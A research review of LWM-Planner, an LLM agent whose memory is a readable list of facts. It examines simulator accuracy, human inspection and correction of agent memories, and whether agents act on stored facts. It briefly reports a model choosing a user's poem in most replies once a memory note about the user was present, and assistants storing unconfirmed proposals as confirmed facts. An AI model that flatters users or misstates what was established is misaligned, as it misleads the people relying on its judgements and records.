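A false fact in the agent's memory could cause this kind of failure. An error about where an object is could spoil every later attempt, whereas ReAct begins each episode afresh and doesn't carry mistakes over. But bad simulations could also make the planner fail, and Holt and colleagues publish the agent's facts only for the lake, so we can't check whether false facts were the cause.

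### How many runs lie behind the numbers

The caption of the main results gives ten random seeds (independent runs) and the text gives three, but neither number fits every entry. ALFWorld returns are whole numbers, so an average of ten runs can have only one decimal place. LWM-Planner's unrounded average on ALFWorld-B is 22.89, which fits nine runs.

The results for the 134 tasks appear twice with identical numbers, described once as single runs and once as averages over three runs. They are almost certainly single runs, because the individual task results for LWM-Planner contain exactly 11 zeros, which gives the reported 91.8%. The intervals therefore measure variation between tasks, not between repeated runs.

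Repeating an experiment could give very different results. ALFWorld-A is task 90 in the full set, where ReAct with facts scored 20 and plain ReAct scored 5. In the main results, ReAct with facts scored 4.7 and plain ReAct scored 12.6. So the finding that facts without search do worse than no facts on this task is not secure. The firmest results are the very large gain from facts on the lake and the planner's higher average return over the 134 tasks.

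### How accurately language models simulate text environments

The planner's scores depend on how accurate the simulator's predictions are. Holt and colleagues describe a test that would replace the simulator with the real environment to show how much the simulator's errors reduce the agent's performance, but they didn't run it. Other researchers have measured the accuracy of such simulators directly.

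The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) traces the doubts about prompted simulators to a 2024 study of text games, in which even strong models had trouble with arithmetic and with changes the environment makes on its own. In *From Word to World* (2025), Li, Wang and colleagues tested newer models on ALFWorld and counted a prediction as correct only if it matched the real observation and reward exactly. GPT-4o, the model used in LWM-Planner, was right 44% of the time, and 57% with three examples in its prompt. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 77% with examples.

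If errors were independent, an accuracy of 57% would mean that only 18% of three-step simulations are right throughout. But the test required exact matches, and a planner doesn't need the exact wording. GPT-5's accuracy rose from 35% to 67% with three examples, which suggests that many of its errors were in format. The test was easier than LWM-Planner's task in one respect, because Li and colleagues gave the simulator a full description of the initial state. LWM-Planner's agent has to open a closed drawer to learn what is in it, after which a fact memory can supply that knowledge.

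Training works much better than prompting. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on 40,000 ALFWorld trajectories predicted more than 99% of steps exactly. It is the most accurate simulator in this comparison, but its knowledge is in its weights, where nobody can read it.

Newer models still often mispredict the results of actions. *GlobeBench* (Saban, Bannur and colleagues, 2026) gave 20 models a history of actions and results from software, games and other environments, and asked each one to predict the result of one more action. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, was right on 49.6% of 1,632 items, and the runner-up on 28.1%. Average accuracy was 43% when the action changed nothing and 5% when it also changed things it didn't name.

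One of their examples comes from a game with a limit on crafting. Qwen 3.8 Max predicted that the player would craft another item, although earlier moves had used up the limit. The prediction makes sense for that action alone but doesn't account for something that happened eleven turns before.

These scores don't apply directly to a frozen lake. Most of the hardest items are artificial audits hundreds of turns long, in which one wrong value makes the whole answer wrong, while a move on the lake changes only the agent's position. The scores matter more for an agent in an office system or a large software project, where one action can have many indirect effects. Saban and colleagues also test only one step at a time, so they don't measure how errors build up.

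Long, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Traces to Agentic Worlds*, tested whole episodes by letting an agent play ALFWorld inside a simulator and then replaying its actions in the real game. With an ordinary prompted simulator, the agent succeeded in 97% of simulated episodes, but only 3% of the action sequences worked in the real game. In one case, the agent used a "put" command that the game doesn't support, but the simulator reported that the object was in place and stayed consistent with that mistake for the rest of the episode.

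LWM-Planner is less prone to this problem because it chooses from a list of legal actions and observes the real result after every move. A false prediction can distort one three-step search, but the next search starts from the real result. Within a search, though, the planner picks the action with the highest score, so it tends to pick actions it has overestimated.

Written knowledge of the environment helped a great deal. Long and colleagues built a "worldbook" of rules, notes and original transitions from 40 recorded ALFWorld successes, and a second program kept track of the current state. With this simulator, 85% of the action sequences worked in the real game. In a separate test on a computer terminal, adding rules and notes to a basic description of the actions and state variables did not improve predictions, but adding recorded transitions did.

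A simulator also has to apply the knowledge in its prompt. In *Neuro-Symbolic Synergy for World Modeling*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose the correct next state from several options in WebShop, a simulated online shop. A model with 1 billion parameters chose correctly 22% of the time, with or without written rules in its prompt. When the researchers turned rules into code that rescored the model's options, accuracy rose to 81%.

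## What a reader can see and correct in a fact memory

LWM-Planner puts its facts into prompts for a language model, but people can read them too. Holt and colleagues suggest that this helps with debugging and oversight, though their experiments measure only the agent's performance, and their submission checklist marks research with human subjects as "not applicable". *Leveraging Learned Programmatic Facts for Enhanced LLM Agent Planning and World Modeling*, a conference abstract about a very similar agent, claims that the facts enhance interpretability, but the results it mentions also concern performance. Still, the log from the frozen lake is detailed enough to work out what a reader could have done with the list of facts.

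### Reading the agent's map

After episode 3 the list contains four holes, which a reader can mark on a 4×4 grid in a few seconds. After episode 7 it has 16 entries, which cover every tile except (2,0). A reader could not get such a map by looking at a model's weights.

The map is right only if the reader takes the coordinates in the same order as the simulator. "(1,0) is a hole" refers to the tile below the start if the row comes first, but to the tile on the right, which is the only safe first step, if the horizontal coordinate comes first. The two orders are easy to confuse because the log puts the row first, while Holt and colleagues' prompt specification uses the pattern `hole_at(x,y)` for this game.

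The list also has to contain whatever the agent relies on. The simulator seems to treat unknown tiles as ice, an important assumption that the list after episode 3 doesn't mention. Upreti and colleagues list seven kinds of knowledge that an agent's world model needs, including the effects of its actions, the goal of its task and the limits of its own abilities. Of the seven, the lake's list covers only particular facts about the world. The agent's knowledge of the other six kinds, if it has any, is in the environment description or the weights.

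### Predicting the next move

Suppose a reader assumes that the agent always moves right or down, towards the goal, and never steps onto a hole on its list. If the agent walked straight to (2,2) in episode 5, it made 21 moves in its first six episodes. For 14 of those moves, the list and the edge of the board left only one option, and the agent took it every time. For another six, neither the tile to the right nor the tile below was on the list, so the reader would have had to guess.

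The remaining move ended episode 5. The tile on the agent's right was known ice, but the agent moved down and fell. Almost any reader would have predicted a move to the right. So a reader could use the list to predict very well which tiles the agent would avoid, but it was a poor guide to what the agent would do about unknown tiles. From episode 6 on, the agent mostly repeated the six-move route, which anyone could predict.

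Proving that an entry caused the agent's move requires more than a correct prediction. Someone has to change the entries in experiments and watch what happens.

Predictions from the lake's list are also easier because an entry about a tile matters mainly for routes across that tile. Notes about people can affect answers where a reader wouldn't expect it. *The Memory Trap* (2026) asked Opus 4.8, a model from Anthropic, which of two poems was better, and told it that the user had written one of them. Without a memory, the model chose the user's poem in 0 of 40 replies. With a note about the user in its memory, it did so in 26 of 40. One note recorded that the user had stopped showing people their knitting after feeling picked apart, and with that note the model chose the user's poem all four times. The note is easy to understand, but few readers would expect it to change a judgement about poetry.

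### Comparing the list before and after an episode

After each of the early failures, the single new entry tells the reader where the agent fell.

In episode 7, the agent walked the safe route to the goal. The model then added holes at (0,3), (3,0) and (3,1), although the agent had never stood on any of these tiles. Anyone who compared the new entries with the episode would see that they were guesses. The guesses were reasonable, because once the safe route is known, each remaining tile has a 90% chance of being a hole. But the chance that all three are right is only 73% (0.9 cubed). On this board, all three were right.

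A reader needs the episode as well as the two lists to make this comparison, because a guessed hole looks the same as an observed one. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) found a similar problem in two personal assistants, Hermes and OpenJarvis. Its audit replayed conversations in which the user had never acknowledged certain proposals, then checked what the assistants had stored. Of the unacknowledged proposals that reached the memory, 86–100% appeared as confirmed information. Detecting this required the conversations, because an accepted proposal and an ignored one would look the same in the memory itself.

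The order of the entries can mislead too. The log puts the newest entries first, so an entry's position shows roughly when the model wrote it. The agent learned that "(3,2) is a hole" by falling into it in episode 5, but the model later wrote the entry again, so it appears among the guesses from episode 7. A reader who dated the entries by position would mistake this observation for another guess.

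### Tracing a failure to an entry

When the agent falls into a hole, the list helps a reader locate the fault. If the hole was on the list, the simulator or the planner mishandled a true fact. If the list described the tile as ice, the memory was false. If the list had no entry for the tile, the agent had either never learned about it or lost what it knew.

A reader needs the list as it stood when the agent made the move. For instance, when Reflexion fell into (0,2) a second time, a copy of the lessons then in its prompt would have shown whether the agent failed to follow its earlier warning or had already lost it.

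A reader can sometimes tell that the list contains a false entry without seeing the board. Suppose the model had added "(1,1) is a hole" after episode 2. The list would then include holes at (1,0), (0,2) and (1,1), which together block every route from the start. Because the game guarantees a route, at least one of the three entries must be false.

The agent itself might never find the error. With the step penalty of 0.01 in Holt and colleagues' sample configuration, wasting all 24 moves lowers the total reward by 0.24, while a predicted fall lowers it by 1.01. So a planner with accurate value estimates would walk back and forth between the first two tiles until the episode ended. It would never step onto (1,1) and observe that the entry is wrong.

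The technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes how Google's model kept text goals and summaries while playing Pokémon. The model became fixated on the tea that a player must bring to a thirsty guard in later remakes. The tea doesn't exist in the original game, which Gemini was playing. The model had probably learned about it from its training data. For a second run, the developers told it to play as if it were new to the game and to disregard its prior knowledge of it.

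The report uses "context poisoning" for cases in which false information about the game spreads through the goals and summaries, which can lead the model to pursue impossible goals for a long time. People could see what had gone wrong because the goals and summaries were in plain text. But the false information was in many places, so correcting it in one place would have left it in the others. This account comes from people who watched the runs, which is weaker evidence than an experiment in which someone corrects the notes and replays the game.

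### Correcting an entry without retraining

If the list contains the false entry "(1,1) is a hole", a person can correct it by changing one word, and the agent can then plan a route through that tile. The correction takes effect in the next episode, because LWM-Planner copies the list at the start of each episode and plans with that copy. This is still far quicker than retraining a model.

To correct an error, a person has to know what is true and find every entry that repeats it. From episode 8 on, the lake's list contained both "(0,1) is ice" and "(0,1) is not a hole". If the tile had been a hole, correcting only one of these entries would have left a contradiction in the list.

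Copies of a fact may also exist outside the list. Holt and colleagues mention briefly that LWM-Planner keeps a set of known terminal observations "across steps", but they don't explain whether the set is kept after an episode ends. If it is, a person who deletes "(1,0) is a hole" from the list would leave "You are at (1,0) on hole" in that set, which the list doesn't show.

More complex agents make this problem worse. *Agentic Memory Management Is the Next Frontier of Information Retrieval* (2026) argues that people need to be able to see, correct and delete what an agent has stored about them. It adds that deletion has to work even after the system has turned the information into a skill or trained it into its weights.

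### What happens when people manage an agent's memory

The most detailed evidence about people and agent memories concerns coding assistants. For *MemoSync*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 developers who regularly use such agents and went through their memory files with them. The files were in plain text, but 11 of the 12 developers couldn't tell whether the agent had used, ignored or misapplied a particular entry. One developer opened the memory of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and found more than a thousand lines. None of the 12 maintained the memory continuously, and ten usually checked it only when something had gone wrong.

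The researchers then ran an experiment in which 132 people each built two web applications over four sessions. All of them used the same coding agent, but with one of three kinds of memory:

- a text file that both the person and the agent could edit
- an automatic memory, which people could view only as a summary and change only by asking the agent
- MemoSync, an interface in which people approve or edit each proposed entry, choose which entries apply to a request, and afterwards see whether the agent followed them

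After each session, participants rated how closely each stored entry matched what they wanted the agent to remember. The average was 88% with MemoSync, 78% with the automatic memory and 66% with the text file, which people could read and edit most freely. The text file also did poorly at keeping the rules of different projects apart, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that participants lost track of its contents as it grew. People who used MemoSync also built better applications and didn't report a higher workload, although they spent more effort checking and editing the memory.

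These results suggest that people need more than a readable file to keep a memory in order. They are weaker evidence that people understand what is in it. The questionnaire showed participants only the entries in the memory, so it couldn't detect missing ones. An agent that had stored only half of what a person wanted could still have scored 100%. People who had approved the entries themselves were also likely to rate them highly.

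Zhang and colleagues attribute MemoSync's advantage mainly to more accurate monitoring, meaning that participants knew better what the agent remembered. But every entry in the questionnaire was in the memory. A participant who assumed that the agent remembered everything would therefore have got a perfect score on the memory's content, the part of the measure on which MemoSync helped most.

The coding agent's memory also differs from the lake's in what makes an entry right. "Use this package manager" is right if the developer wants it, whereas "(1,0) is a hole" is true or false regardless of what anyone wants. People can judge the first kind of entry from their own preferences, but they need evidence about the environment to judge the second.

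Length is a problem for both kinds. *Semantic Commit* (2025) tested an interface for updating lists such as an AI system's memory of its user. Its lists had 30 entries because pilot studies suggested that finding conflicts by hand becomes unwieldy at about that length. LWM-Planner's list had 16 entries after eight episodes on a lake with 16 tiles, but the 8×8 lake has 64 tiles and the memory can hold 200 facts.

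Other studies measure how well people feel they understand a memory. *What should AI forget?* (2026) adapted four questionnaire items on how understandable and predictable a system's memory management seems. But people can feel that they understand an agent and still be wrong about it, as a confident reader of the lake's list would have been at the end of episode 5. A better test for a planning agent would have people read the list and predict the agent's next move.

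### Programs make default assumptions visible

A more formal world model can fix some of the weaknesses of plain sentences. After episode 3, a short program could represent what the agent knows about the lake:

```
holes = {(1,0), (2,1), (0,2), (1,3)}

def predict(tile):
    if tile == (3,3):
        return "goal", 1
    if tile in holes:
        return "hole", -1
    return "ice", 0
```

The last line contains the assumption missing from the list of facts, that every other tile is ice. A program has to return something for every tile, so its author can't leave that assumption out. A reader who knows that nine in ten tiles off the path are holes would immediately question that line.

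A program is also easy to test by running it on every recorded step and comparing its predictions with the recorded results. If it put the first hole at (0,1) instead of (1,0), it would fail on episode 0. Because a computer executes the program exactly as written, correcting the set of holes is certain to change the predictions.

WorldCoder (2024) learns a world model as a Python program and uses it for planning. According to *Object-Centric Environment Modeling for Agentic Tasks* (2026), researchers have mostly studied such programs in environments with few possible actions and clearly defined states. A complete program for a simulated household is much harder to write.

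*Object-Centric Environment Modeling* (OCM) models only part of the agent's environment. The agent writes Python classes for the kinds of objects it finds there, and separate files that use these classes to record useful procedures. After each episode, the agent updates its code and keeps the update only if all the files run without errors.

This check shows only that the code runs, so a program with the hole in the wrong place would pass. OCM's developers acknowledge that the check doesn't prove the model correct, and present it as a way to keep the parts of the code compatible.

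The other agents compared with OCM all used GPT-4.1-mini and learned as they went along. ScienceWorld is a text game of simple science experiments, and PlanCraft is a crafting game. The figures are the percentage of tasks each agent completed.

| Agent | What it keeps | ScienceWorld | ALFWorld | PlanCraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | Nothing between episodes | 20.8 | 29.9 | 41.0 |
| Reflexion | Lessons in plain language | 32.2 | 30.6 | 47.0 |
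| ExpeL | Lessons in plain language | 30.2 | 60.1 | 36.8 |
| WALL-E | Rules | 23.7 | 27.6 | 34.2 |
| WorldCoder | A program that predicts outcomes | 24.2 | 25.4 | 36.8 |
| OCM | Object classes and procedures in code | 34.8 | 41.7 | 49.6 |

OCM did best in two of the three games, but ExpeL's plain lessons beat it by 18 points in ALFWorld. WorldCoder and WALL-E did worse than ReAct in two games, although ReAct has no lasting memory. WorldCoder and WALL-E may be capable of better results, because a competing system's developers ran the tests in environments that don't suit complete programs. But the results show that a more formal memory isn't automatically more useful.

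OCM also stores different things from a fact memory. It is meant to store general rules, such as that closed containers have to be opened, and to leave out particular facts, such as that a certain cabinet was closed in one episode. That makes its knowledge easier to reuse in other tasks. On the frozen lake, however, the agent needs the particular facts, because the description already contains the general rules.

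### Rules that correct a language model

WALL-E, also from 2024, learns rules about an environment. According to Zhao and colleagues, the original version adds the rules to the language model's prompt in plain language. WALL-E 2.0 turns them into executable functions but still returns the functions' output to the model as text, which the model can misinterpret or ignore.

Their own system, NeSyS, takes this decision away from the language model. The model assigns a probability p to each possible next state, and a set of Python rules gives each state a score. A program then calculates

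p̃ = p · exp(γE)

where E is the weighted sum of the rules' scores, and chooses the state with the highest p̃. The factor γ is 1 plus the difference between the logarithms of the highest and lowest probabilities, so it is larger when the model has a strong preference.

Suppose the model gives ice an 80% probability and a hole 20% when the agent moves down from the start. A rule with weight 1 lists (1,0) as a known hole and gives ice a score of −1. Then γ = 1 + ln(0.8/0.2), or about 2.39, and the value for ice falls from 0.8 to about 0.07. The value for the hole stays at 0.2, so the prediction changes to a hole. The formula ensures that a single rule at full strength can overturn even a very confident prediction.

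Zhao and colleagues have a language model write rules that correct errors on a development set, a collection of questions used to improve the system. They keep a rule only if it raises accuracy on that set. Like LWM-Planner's filter, this check tests a rule on the same data used to write it, but they then freeze the rules and measure the system's accuracy on new questions.

In ScienceWorld, a model with 1 billion parameters chose the correct next state 32% of the time. Adding WALL-E-style rules to its prompt raised this to 38%, and NeSyS raised it to 49%. After training on part of the game's data, the model reached 62% by itself and 68% with NeSyS, but adding rules to its prompt lowered its accuracy slightly, to 60%.

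The same experiments give a rough measure of how complete the readable part of the system is. In ScienceWorld, the final version's rules alone were 55% accurate, 14 points below the full system. In WebShop, they were 91.5% accurate, compared with 92.2% for the full system. Reading all the rules would therefore show a person almost everything behind the system's accuracy in WebShop, but leave out a good deal in ScienceWorld. LWM-Planner has no comparable figure because its facts can't make predictions without the language model.

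NeSyS is harder to read than a list of facts. A reader has to understand Python, and no single rule determines a prediction, because the program adds up the rules' weighted scores and combines them with the model's probabilities.

### A model that can be run, questioned and probed

*Learning Explicit Behavioral Models with Adaptive Questions and World-Model Probes* (Shindo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tests most thoroughly whether a readable model is also accurate. Its Explicit Symbolic Behavioral Model (ESBM) describes both how an agent acts and how its environment works. It contains definitions that turn observations into symbolic facts, weighted rules for choosing actions, short procedures with a maximum length, and "mechanisms" that predict the effects of actions. A language model proposes changes to these parts but doesn't choose the agent's actions.

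A program chooses the agent's action by adding up, for each possible action, the weights of the rules that recommend it and whose conditions are met, then picking the action with the highest total. On the lake, one rule might recommend moving down when there is a hole on the right, with a weight of 5, and another might recommend moving right when the goal is further right, with a weight of 2. At (0,1), the agent would move down. A reader could work this out exactly, without guessing how a language model will interpret a sentence.

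Shindo and colleagues test the model's knowledge in two ways. In the first, a separate language model receives questions about the game, along with extracts from the ESBM and from recorded episodes. An answer counts only if it is correct and the extracts support it. In the second, the researchers save the state of the game and run the same sequence of actions in the real game and in the mechanisms. Some sequences are counterfactual, meaning they replace actions the agent took with others. The mechanisms then have to predict events that weren't in the original episode, which avoids a weakness of LWM-Planner's filter.

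A proposed change normally has to improve the game score, the answers or the predictions by a minimum amount, without making any of the others much worse. The table shows the results for three Atari-style games. The last two columns give the share of changes in the game that each model predicted correctly in counterfactual runs. The decision tree is a simple machine-learning model for comparison.

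| Game | All questions | Counterfactual questions | ESBM, counterfactual runs | Decision tree, counterfactual runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kangaroo | 95% | 96% | 61% | 21% |
| Seaquest | 73% | 79% | 55% | 17% |
| King Kong | 86% | 95% | 38% | 14% |

The ESBM predicts much better than the decision tree, but it scores far lower on predictions than on answers to questions. In King Kong, it supported correct answers to 95% of the questions about what would happen if something were different. When the researchers ran such alternatives, its mechanisms predicted only 38% of the changes. The two tests use different items and scoring, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. The questions may also be too easy, since their "correct" answers can be taken from mechanisms that the ESBM has already accepted. Good answers about a world model are therefore not enough to show that it predicts well.

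The explicit rules did not lower the agent's scores. The ESBM averaged 104,010 points in Kangaroo, compared with 96,800 for a similar symbolic agent that learned from the score alone, and it also averaged higher in the other two games. When the researchers made the games harder, for example by speeding up the monkeys in Kangaroo, the ESBM regained 86% to 94% of its original score after further learning. PPO, a standard method that trains a neural network, regained 53% to 66% with the same amount of new experience. This supports the idea that small edits to an explicit model can repair an agent's behaviour. But a language model made the edits, so the experiment doesn't show that people could do the same.

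The method also needs a game that researchers can save and restart at any point, and a reliable way to turn what is on the screen into symbols. The ESBM can express only what its vocabulary covers. If a guard started demanding a password, an agent with a fact memory could write that down, but an ESBM without a symbol for passwords could not record it.

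## Whether the agent acts on the facts it stores

Anyone who changes a rule in the ESBM can calculate how the agent's next move will change. Changing a fact in LWM-Planner is not guaranteed to have a predictable effect, because the language model that reads the facts may follow them, misread them, or predict what it would have predicted without them.

To test whether a memory is faithful, someone has to change an entry, keep everything else the same and check whether the agent's behaviour changes accordingly. There are several ways to change an entry:

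- Deleting it shows whether the agent acts differently without it.
- Replacing it with irrelevant or meaningless text removes the content but keeps a block of text in the prompt, in case the block alone has an effect.
- Replacing it with a contrary statement, such as "(1,0) is ice", shows whether behaviour changes in the direction the entry implies.

*Causal Intervention-Based Memory Selection for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) proposes using a similar test to choose memories. For each candidate memory, it compares the model's behaviour without the memory, with it, and with an altered version. It then selects the memories that improve the answer.

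If deleting an entry doesn't change what the agent does, the agent may have ignored the entry, or it may have had the same information from elsewhere. LWM-Planner's model can also draw on its training and the rest of the prompt. Deleting "(3,3) is the goal", for example, should change nothing, because that entry only repeats the environment description. A test therefore has to use a fact that the model can get only from the memory.

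### When a program applies the rules

Some agents use a program to apply what they have learned, so the language model cannot ignore it. *EvoBelief* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent whose language model proposes actions and predicts their results without seeing the learned rules. In three of the paper's four test environments, a program then checks which rules apply, corrects the predictions, and can reject an action or insert a missing step. The program also records every action that a rule changed.

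In one ALFWorld task, the agent had to cool a mug and put it in a cabinet. The language model predicted that the agent could cool the mug while standing at a countertop across the kitchen from the fridge. A learned rule required the agent to stand at the open fridge, so the agent walked there first and finished in 10 decisions. A version without learned rules tried to cool the mug from the countertop and had not finished after 50 decisions.

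Wang and colleagues also used MiniGrid, a simple grid game, with rules that contradict common sense. In one variant, the agent can lift a box only while the door is shut and its hands are empty. The version without learned rules solved none of 120 episodes, while EvoBelief solved 62% of the first 60 and 95% of the rest. EvoBelief ran experiments to learn the rules, and those experiments could have helped in other ways. But success fell when the researchers kept the experiments and stopped the agent from carrying out plans based on the rules, so the rules themselves helped.

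### Agents that ignored their lessons

*Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (ICML, 2026) is the broadest test of agents that read their memories as text. It covers four agent designs, 13 language models and nine environments, which range from exam questions and arithmetic puzzles to websites and ALFWorld. The researchers distinguish raw experience (records of successful episodes) from condensed experience (lessons and strategies distilled from episodes).

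ExpeL gathers both episodes and lessons before the test begins. Dynamic Cheatsheet updates its collection of heuristics, solution templates and code while it works. G-Memory shares episodes and lessons among cooperating agents, while ReasoningBank gives its agent only lessons.

The researchers emptied the section for raw episodes, shuffled the steps within each episode, or substituted episodes from unrelated tasks. They also emptied the lessons section, corrupted some of the words in the lessons, or replaced the lessons with rows of symbols or irrelevant statements such as "Literature contains various genres and styles." In further runs, they removed each section completely.

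Changing the episodes usually lowered success far more than changing the lessons. G-Memory with the model Qwen3-235B solved 78.4% of 134 ALFWorld tasks. Replacing its reference episodes with unrelated ones lowered this to 47.8%, while replacing its lessons with symbols lowered it to 77.6%, a loss of one task. With GPT-5.2, shuffling the steps of the agents' own earlier episodes lowered success from 75.4% to 47.0%, while changes to the lessons had small or inconsistent effects.

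The difference persisted with stronger models. Claude Sonnet 4.6, running in ExpeL, correctly answered 53% of 100 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles. With altered lessons, it correctly answered between 47% and 56%. Six Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters also showed the pattern in ExpeL, although the larger ones solved more tasks.

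ReasoningBank supplies no episodes, so they can't have drawn the model's attention away from its lessons. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, removing the lessons lowered success in all four groups of web tasks, but replacing them with irrelevant statements or symbols made little difference and sometimes raised success slightly. The researchers suggest that the benefit may come from the presence or format of a text block rather than its meaning. Repeated runs would make this result more convincing, because it's unclear how much chance contributed. The settings for ReasoningBank list both a temperature of 0.7, which implies random sampling, and greedy decoding, which implies none.

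The tests are also limited as measures of faithfulness. They mostly compare success rates, but an agent can change its behaviour and still succeed. The worked example of a corrupted lesson replaces a few words with error markers and leaves most of the advice readable, so an agent that understood the lesson might act on it as before. Raw episodes also show the model what valid actions look like, so some of the damage from altering them may come from losing a good demonstration or following a bad one, rather than from losing knowledge of the environment.

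### Why lessons had so little effect

The researchers give three explanations. The first is that many lessons are vague or don't fit the situation. They examined web tasks that ReasoningBank solved without lessons but failed with them. In some, the lesson distracted the agent from its task. In others, the agent relied on wrong assumptions about the website or drew a conclusion too early. Distraction accounted for 61–87% of these failures with two Qwen3 models and 19–45% with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

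These cases are hard to reconcile with the claim that agents ignore lessons, because a lesson can't mislead an agent that ignores it. In one example, a customer asked about the refund for an order cancelled in 2022. The agent recalled a lesson against opening an order's details when the total is already visible, so it reported the visible total. Without the lessons, it opened an order's details and reported $365.42.

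The paper counts the second answer as correct, but another of its examples dates the same order to May 2023, so the label is almost certainly wrong. This is a reason for caution about the percentages above, though the example still shows an agent following a lesson.

The second explanation is that models give lessons little weight. The researchers used gradients, which measure how strongly a small change in each part of the prompt would affect the output. In Qwen3 models playing ALFWorld, lessons had little influence and past episodes had a moderate influence, while the current episode dominated the later layers. But they measured this just before the agent's final action. A lesson about where to look for a mug matters most at the start of an episode, so the measurement may understate the influence of such lessons.

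The third explanation is that a model sometimes already knows enough. ExpeL was tested on two more sets of 100 questions, where each question requires several facts. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers, with the range across the alterations.

| Model | Question set | Original memory | Episodes altered | Lessons altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 2WikiMultiHopQA | 62 | 63–65 | 63–65 |
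| Qwen3-32B | MuSiQue | 48 | 43–47 | 44–47 |
| Qwen3-14B | 2WikiMultiHopQA | 60 | 55–60 | 56–60 |
| Qwen3-14B | MuSiQue | 37 | 41–42 | 34–44 |

Even the raw episodes made little difference here. An episode about one set of people and films doesn't contain the answer to a question about another, so the agent loses little by ignoring it.

### Agents that copied their records

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, found that agents followed their memories closely and copied the mistakes in them, which looks like the opposite problem. One agent writes code to answer questions about hospital records, another predicts a car's path, and a third classifies attacks on computer networks. Each stores past tasks with its own outputs, then retrieves one to four similar ones as examples for a new task.

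Xiong and colleagues found that the more closely a new task resembled the one in the retrieved record, the more closely the agent's output resembled the stored output. They call this "experience-following". The correlation alone doesn't prove that the agent copied the stored output, since similar tasks often have similar correct answers.

A further experiment in the 2025 version of the paper provides better evidence. Xiong and colleagues gave the driving agent the same retrieved records but replaced its stored outputs with correct ones. The agent did better with the correct outputs, and the gap widened over time when it stored every output. Errors in old records evidently affected new outputs, which then became records themselves.

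What the agents stored greatly affected how often they succeeded. With a fixed memory of 180 correct examples, the driving agent succeeded 40.5% of the time. Its success rate fell to 32.5% when the agent added all its own outputs to memory and rose to 50.9% when it added only those close to the correct answer. For the hospital agent, the corresponding figures were 16.9%, 13.0% and 38.9%.

These findings are compatible with the ICML results, because Xiong and colleagues tested raw records, which the ICML agents also used. They also show a drawback of faithfulness. A person can correct an agent through its memory only if the agent follows that memory, but such an agent will also follow false entries.

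### Do atomic facts work like lessons?

Neither study tested atomic facts, but there are reasons to expect the agent to neglect them too. Facts are condensed experience, written by a model and placed in a prompt alongside the current observation and recent history. If language models favour the current episode over everything else, they may overlook facts as easily as lessons.

But the lessons in the ICML study were mostly advice that a capable model wouldn't need. For example, one of ExpeL's lessons recommends refining a search that keeps returning unrelated results. A good model would do that anyway, so replacing the lesson with symbols doesn't hurt its performance. By contrast, a model can't know from training that (1,0) is a hole on a newly generated board.

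The large gain that facts gave ReAct on the lake also suggests that their content matters. Holt and colleagues didn't run a control with irrelevant text, but such text couldn't have shown the agent where the holes were. Their audit with false facts comes closer to testing content, because the simulator's predicted reward depended on whether the added sentence described (0,2) as a hole or a goal. But the audit didn't check whether the agent's move also changed.

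Lessons also seem to help more when they contain something the model doesn't know. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 20 new text games with hidden rules, some of them deliberately odd. In one game, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion, but hard work doesn't. The table gives normalised scores averaged over all episodes.

| What the agent keeps between episodes | Claude Opus 5 | Kimi K3 |
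|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 36.6 | 31.9 |
| Reflexion's lessons | 48.8 | 40.4 |
| Complete histories | 48.2 | 48.0 |

Lessons helped both models, and with Opus 5 they worked as well as complete histories. Li and colleagues didn't replace the lessons with symbols, so this isn't a direct test of faithfulness. Still, it seems unlikely that meaningless text could teach an agent to steal lunches.

They also describe a case in which a false rule held an agent back. In a game about combining ingredients to make gems, one combination failed, and the EvoTest method added a rule to the agent's prompt that forbade many others, including one that would have worked. EvoTest rewrites the agent's instructions, which may carry more authority than a list of memories.

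An agent can also apply a rule correctly and still plan badly. In a game about an inn, Opus 5 correctly stated which rooms were unsafe for which guests, but it assigned rooms one guest at a time and left no safe room for a later arrival. A researcher who looked only at the final score could have mistaken this for a failure to use the memory.

How an agent consults its memory may also affect whether it acts on the facts stored there. *Rethinking Experience Utilization in Self-Evolving Language Model Agents* (2026) presents ExpWeaver, which lets an agent consult past experience during its reasoning only when it needs to. LWM-Planner includes the facts in every call, but its simulator predicts the result of one specific move at a time. If that move leads to (1,0), the fact about (1,0) bears directly on the prediction. With a lesson such as "evaluate the safety of the next position", the model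 has to work out when and how to apply it.

For these reasons, the ICML results are probably a poor guide to whether the agent acts on facts about hole positions. They are more worrying for facts that resemble advice, and for facts on topics where the model would answer confidently without them.

### When a fact contradicts the model's expectations

An agent can easily accept a stored fact such as "there is a hole at (1,0)" when the game's description mentions many holes. "Only the blue key opens the red door" is harder to accept because one would expect the key to match the door's color. In the MiniGrid games of Wang and colleagues, this rule holds at first, but after 20 episodes only the green key opens the red door.

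Models usually accept a surprising statement when the task is to answer a question. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, asked five models 450 factual questions, such as who directed a certain film, and put a false answer in the prompt. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the false answer 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. These rates fell to 85.1% and 84.0% when the model had first given its own answer.

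Models accepted false statements less often when the fact was well known. After giving its own answer, Llama 4 Maverick accepted 85% of the false statements about obscure subjects and 54% of those about popular ones. Models also followed false statements less often when prompted to use their own knowledge, at rates from 6% to 71% depending on the model.

Whether an agent acts on a stored fact also depends on how plausible the fact is. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) told models to answer only from a passage, even if it contradicted what they had learned in training. GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower when the passage contradicted its training with an implausible claim than when the passage agreed with it. An agent may similarly fail to use a fact in its memory that is true but seems unlikely.

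LWM-Planner's simulator makes each prediction in a separate call, which resembles the condition where models almost always accepted the statement. ReAct writes down its thoughts and may reread them on later turns, so it could be more like a model that has already committed to an answer. No one has tested this comparison with a fact memory.

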